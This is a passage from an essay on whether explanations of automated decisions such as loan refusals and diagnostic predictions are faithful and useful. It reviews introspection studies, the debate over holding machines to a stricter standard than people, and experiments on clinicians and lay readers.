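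The correlation between a person's reported and estimated weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of movies. About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. Without them, the correlations for homes were still 0.75 and 0.82. A group of 147 decision scientists had expected an average of 0.44.

Morris and colleagues also paid other people to study a participant's choices and work out the weights. The participants' correlations were 27 to 78 percent higher than these observers', though the two should have been about the same if Nisbett and Wilson were right that people explain themselves much as an outsider would. The participants may have had insight into how they were choosing, or they may have known other things about themselves, such as that they hate small homes. They were worse at describing their method,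 such as whether they had ignored all but one attribute. Between 35 and 47 percent described their method completely correctly, compared with the 17 percent expected from guessing.

Farber (2026), a student thesis on food choices, suggests the opposite. Only 12.9 percent of 471 people ranked as most important the same attribute that their choices revealed, when random guessing among nine attributes would match about 11 percent of the time. But each person made only 27 choices. Morris and colleagues had used 100 because their simulations showed that accurate measurement of the weights required that many. Some of Farber's participants may therefore have ranked their top attribute correctly but failed to match because the estimates were wrong.

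The stockings and homes experiments conflict less than they seem to. Morris and colleagues gave people a table of every attribute that could matter and told them in advance to pay attention to how they chose, whereas nobody shopping for stockings thinks of position as a reason. A loan officer filling in a form could probably say how heavily he weighed debt, but might not know that the applicant's accent also affected his decision. Morris and colleagues warn that people may be especially unable or unwilling to report social biases.

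### Whether machines face a double standard

Some philosophers conclude that it is unfair to demand more transparency from machines than from people. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that people overestimate how transparent human decision-makers are. They quote a researcher who says that a human credit checker is more likely to approve a loan for a well-groomed young applicant than for an unshaven one. A judge may decide what outcome would be fair and then search for a precedent that can be made to support it, yet nobody expects the judge to explain the decision by describing what happened in their brain.

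They think a machine's explanation should resemble the ones people give each other. Mary can explain why she stayed home on Saturday by saying that she overspent last week and is saving for a house, without describing her neurons. Similarly, an insurer could tell a driver how much each factor affected her price, or that she would have got the cheapest rate if no more than 10 percent of her driving had been at night. They support a right to explanation but object to rules that would keep an accurate model out of courts or banks because nobody can inspect all its workings.

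They are right about the amount of detail, since few refused applicants want a neural network's arithmetic, but a short explanation still has to be true. Mary's budget explains why she stayed home only if it was her actual reason. US lending law already requires the reasons in a notice to be the ones actually used, whether a model or an employee made the decision. If loan officers often break that rule without knowing it, that is a reason to check them too, but it doesn't excuse a model that gives false reasons.

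Critics have also argued that models deserve a stricter standard because one model can make the same mistake in millions of cases. Zerilli and colleagues answer that a supreme court's rulings also bind a whole country, and that the standard should depend on what is at stake, whether a person or a model decides. The principle is sensible, but it supports the critics. Suppose a bank replaces 500 loan officers with one model. An officer who dislikes beards harms only the bearded applicants he sees, whereas a model with the same fault harms all of them. Under this principle, the bank should therefore examine the model more closely than it examined any one officer.

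Another objection is that people can be held responsible. A manager can question an officer, compare his answers with his other decisions, and discipline him. Zerilli and colleagues reply that penalties are needed only because people have bad motives, which machines lack, but this doesn't address the manager's ability to question the officer.

Giving a reason also changes what people do next, partly because others criticize them for being inconsistent. In follow-up experiments on switched photographs, people who chose again between the same two faces tended to pick the one they had defended. An officer who wrongly says that he refused someone because of her debts may therefore start refusing other people because of theirs. His explanation of her refusal is still false, but it becomes a better guide to his later decisions. A language model normally starts each application afresh, so the reason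 it gave one applicant has no effect on its decision about the next.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that people may be just as opaque as machines, but argues that they are opaque in different ways. Human minds work alike and change slowly, so we know roughly what to expect from them, including their prejudices. AI systems differ from one another and change quickly, and may discriminate in ways nobody has seen before. Arcuschin and colleagues' results on loans and hiring partly support this. The effects of race and gender that did not appear in the models' stated reasons favored minorities and women, and a regulator thinking of human prejudice might not have looked for that.

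The best reason to hold models to a stricter standard than people is that we can test models more thoroughly. A bank can run one application through a model a hundred times and change a single line, but it can't make a loan officer forget an application and decide it again. The officer also has a right to privacy, which a model doesn't. A stricter standard is therefore much easier to meet for models than it would be for people.

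The public may well have a worse reason for being stricter with machines. Emma Young (2022) reports that, according to Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, people object more to opaque algorithms than to opaque human decisions because they wrongly believe they understand how humans decide.

### Clinicians who followed a biased model

A true explanation is of little use if the reader draws the wrong conclusion from it. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians avoid being misled by a bad model. In the study, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read descriptions of patients with sudden breathing failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

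Each clinician first saw two cases without AI, and their accuracy on these was 73.0 percent. They then saw six cases with AI predictions, three from a reasonably accurate model and three from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for example, rated pneumonia as very likely in anyone aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to also receive explanations, which were heat maps showing the parts of the X-ray the model had relied on. The other 231 received no explanations.

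| Model | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased models, clinicians who saw explanations did about 2.3 points better than those who didn't. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the explanations might have undone more than half of the harm from the biased models or made it slightly worse. The experiment is therefore not good evidence that the explanations helped, or proof that they were useless.

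Jabbour and colleagues measured clinicians' accuracy, not how many of them noticed the bias. But clinicians who noticed it could have ignored the model and relied on their own judgment, which was right 73 percent of the time. The Hospitalist reports that most of the drop in accuracy without explanations came from lower specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed conditions the patients didn't have.

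Jabbour told the same publication that the team had meant the explanations to be obvious. The maps for the biased models highlighted areas unrelated to the disease, such as bones with the low density typical of old age. A clinician who understood such a map should have stopped trusting the prediction. Perhaps many didn't understand it, since a patch of color over a bone doesn't show that the model was guessing the patient's age. A plain sentence explaining this might have worked better, but the team didn't test one.

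The participants were younger than average and answered an online survey, so clinicians might behave differently with real patients. Still, the experiment gives serious reason to doubt that doctors will catch a model's mistakes by reading its explanations.

### Explanations that make people agree

Explanations can fail to help even when the model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 percent of the time on their own, 87.7 percent with a model's predictions, and 88.5 percent when they also saw heat maps. The improvement from adding heat maps was not statistically significant. The surgeons went through the three conditions in that order, so practice may account for some of the gains.

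Experiments that use only correct advice can make explanations look better than they are. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports a benefit, but its participants saw only correct advice. Anything that made them agree with the advice more often, even a false explanation, would have raised their scores.

The same danger arises with language models, whose explanations are usually fluent and easy to believe. In a 2025 experiment, Sunnie Kim and colleagues showed 308 people a language model's answers to factual questions, with or without explanations. The explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on the incorrect answers when the model provided sources or its explanation contradicted itself.

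This is a problem for a bank that has an employee check its language model's refusals. If each refusal comes with a well-written rationale, she may approve more of both the good and the bad ones, and the bank may mistake her agreement for a safeguard. She would probably do better if the model showed her the lines in the file that it relied on, because she could then read them herself.

Reading an explanation of a wrong prediction sometimes helps. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* (2025), people without medical training interpreted radiology reports. In some cases the person and the AI were both wrong at first, and the person switched to the right answer after seeing the AI's explanation. The explanation apparently helped by prompting them to reconsider the evidence and their own judgment, rather than by leading them to trust the AI.

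### What refused applicants do with reasons

Experiments on loan decisions have mostly asked people how fair a decision seems. In 2023, Mireia Yurrita and colleagues asked 267 people about decisions on imaginary loan applications. Explanations made people feel better informed, and a chance to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. Human oversight made no detectable difference.

Reuben Binns and colleagues compared four styles of explanation in 2018, including one that lists how much each factor counted and one that describes what would have changed the outcome. The style affected how fair people thought a decision was mainly when they could compare several styles. A refused applicant gets only one explanation, so changing its style may do little to change how fair she thinks the decision was.

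Neither team tested whether people could tell a wrong refusal from a right one, or get a wrong one overturned. Those are the results that matter to our applicant. She might find a courteous letter about her debts fair and never learn about the stranger's late payments. A blunt letter listing those payments might make her furious, but she could use it to get the refusal reversed.

People's reasons for wanting an explanation vary with the decision. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* describes two citizens' juries, in which members of the public discussed several uses of AI. The jurors saw little need for an explanation of a stroke diagnosis, partly because doctors don't usually give one. Outside health care, they wanted explanations so that people could improve their prospects. After a refusal, someone with that aim will probably like a letter that recommends paying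 off a debt, even if the debt had nothing to do with the decision.

Researchers therefore need to measure satisfaction, understanding and decision quality separately. The 2026 review of medical imaging shows how easily an explanation can do well on one measure and not on another. In one of its better studies, 118 people without medical expertise rated counterfactual explanations above two other kinds for understanding, trust and satisfaction. The neurosurgeons' experiment measured accuracy instead, and found no significant gain from adding heat maps. Only eight of the studies in the review, or 15.7 percent, had a low risk of bias.

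A useful experiment on loans would plant errors in some applicants' files and not in others. Suppose that, without explanations, people contest 20 percent of the wrong refusals and 20 percent of the right ones. If explanations raise both figures to 40 percent, applicants are complaining more but are no better at spotting mistakes. If the figures become 60 percent for wrong refusals and 10 percent for right ones, the explanations are helping applicants tell the two apart. The experimenters would also have to record the outcome of each complaint, because a bank can ignore a valid complaint.

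### The same letter from two banks

A reader's reaction can't show that an explanation is faithful. Suppose two banks refuse a woman a loan and send her identical letters giving her debts as the reason. One bank's model did base its refusal on her debts, but the other's didn't use them and marked her down for her neighborhood. She will find both letters equally clear, convincing and fair. A panel of lending experts who saw only her file and the letter would also have to give both the same grade.

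Someone would have to test the models to tell the two banks apart, for example by removing the debts from her file and running each model again. The second bank's model would still refuse her, whether or not people liked the letter.
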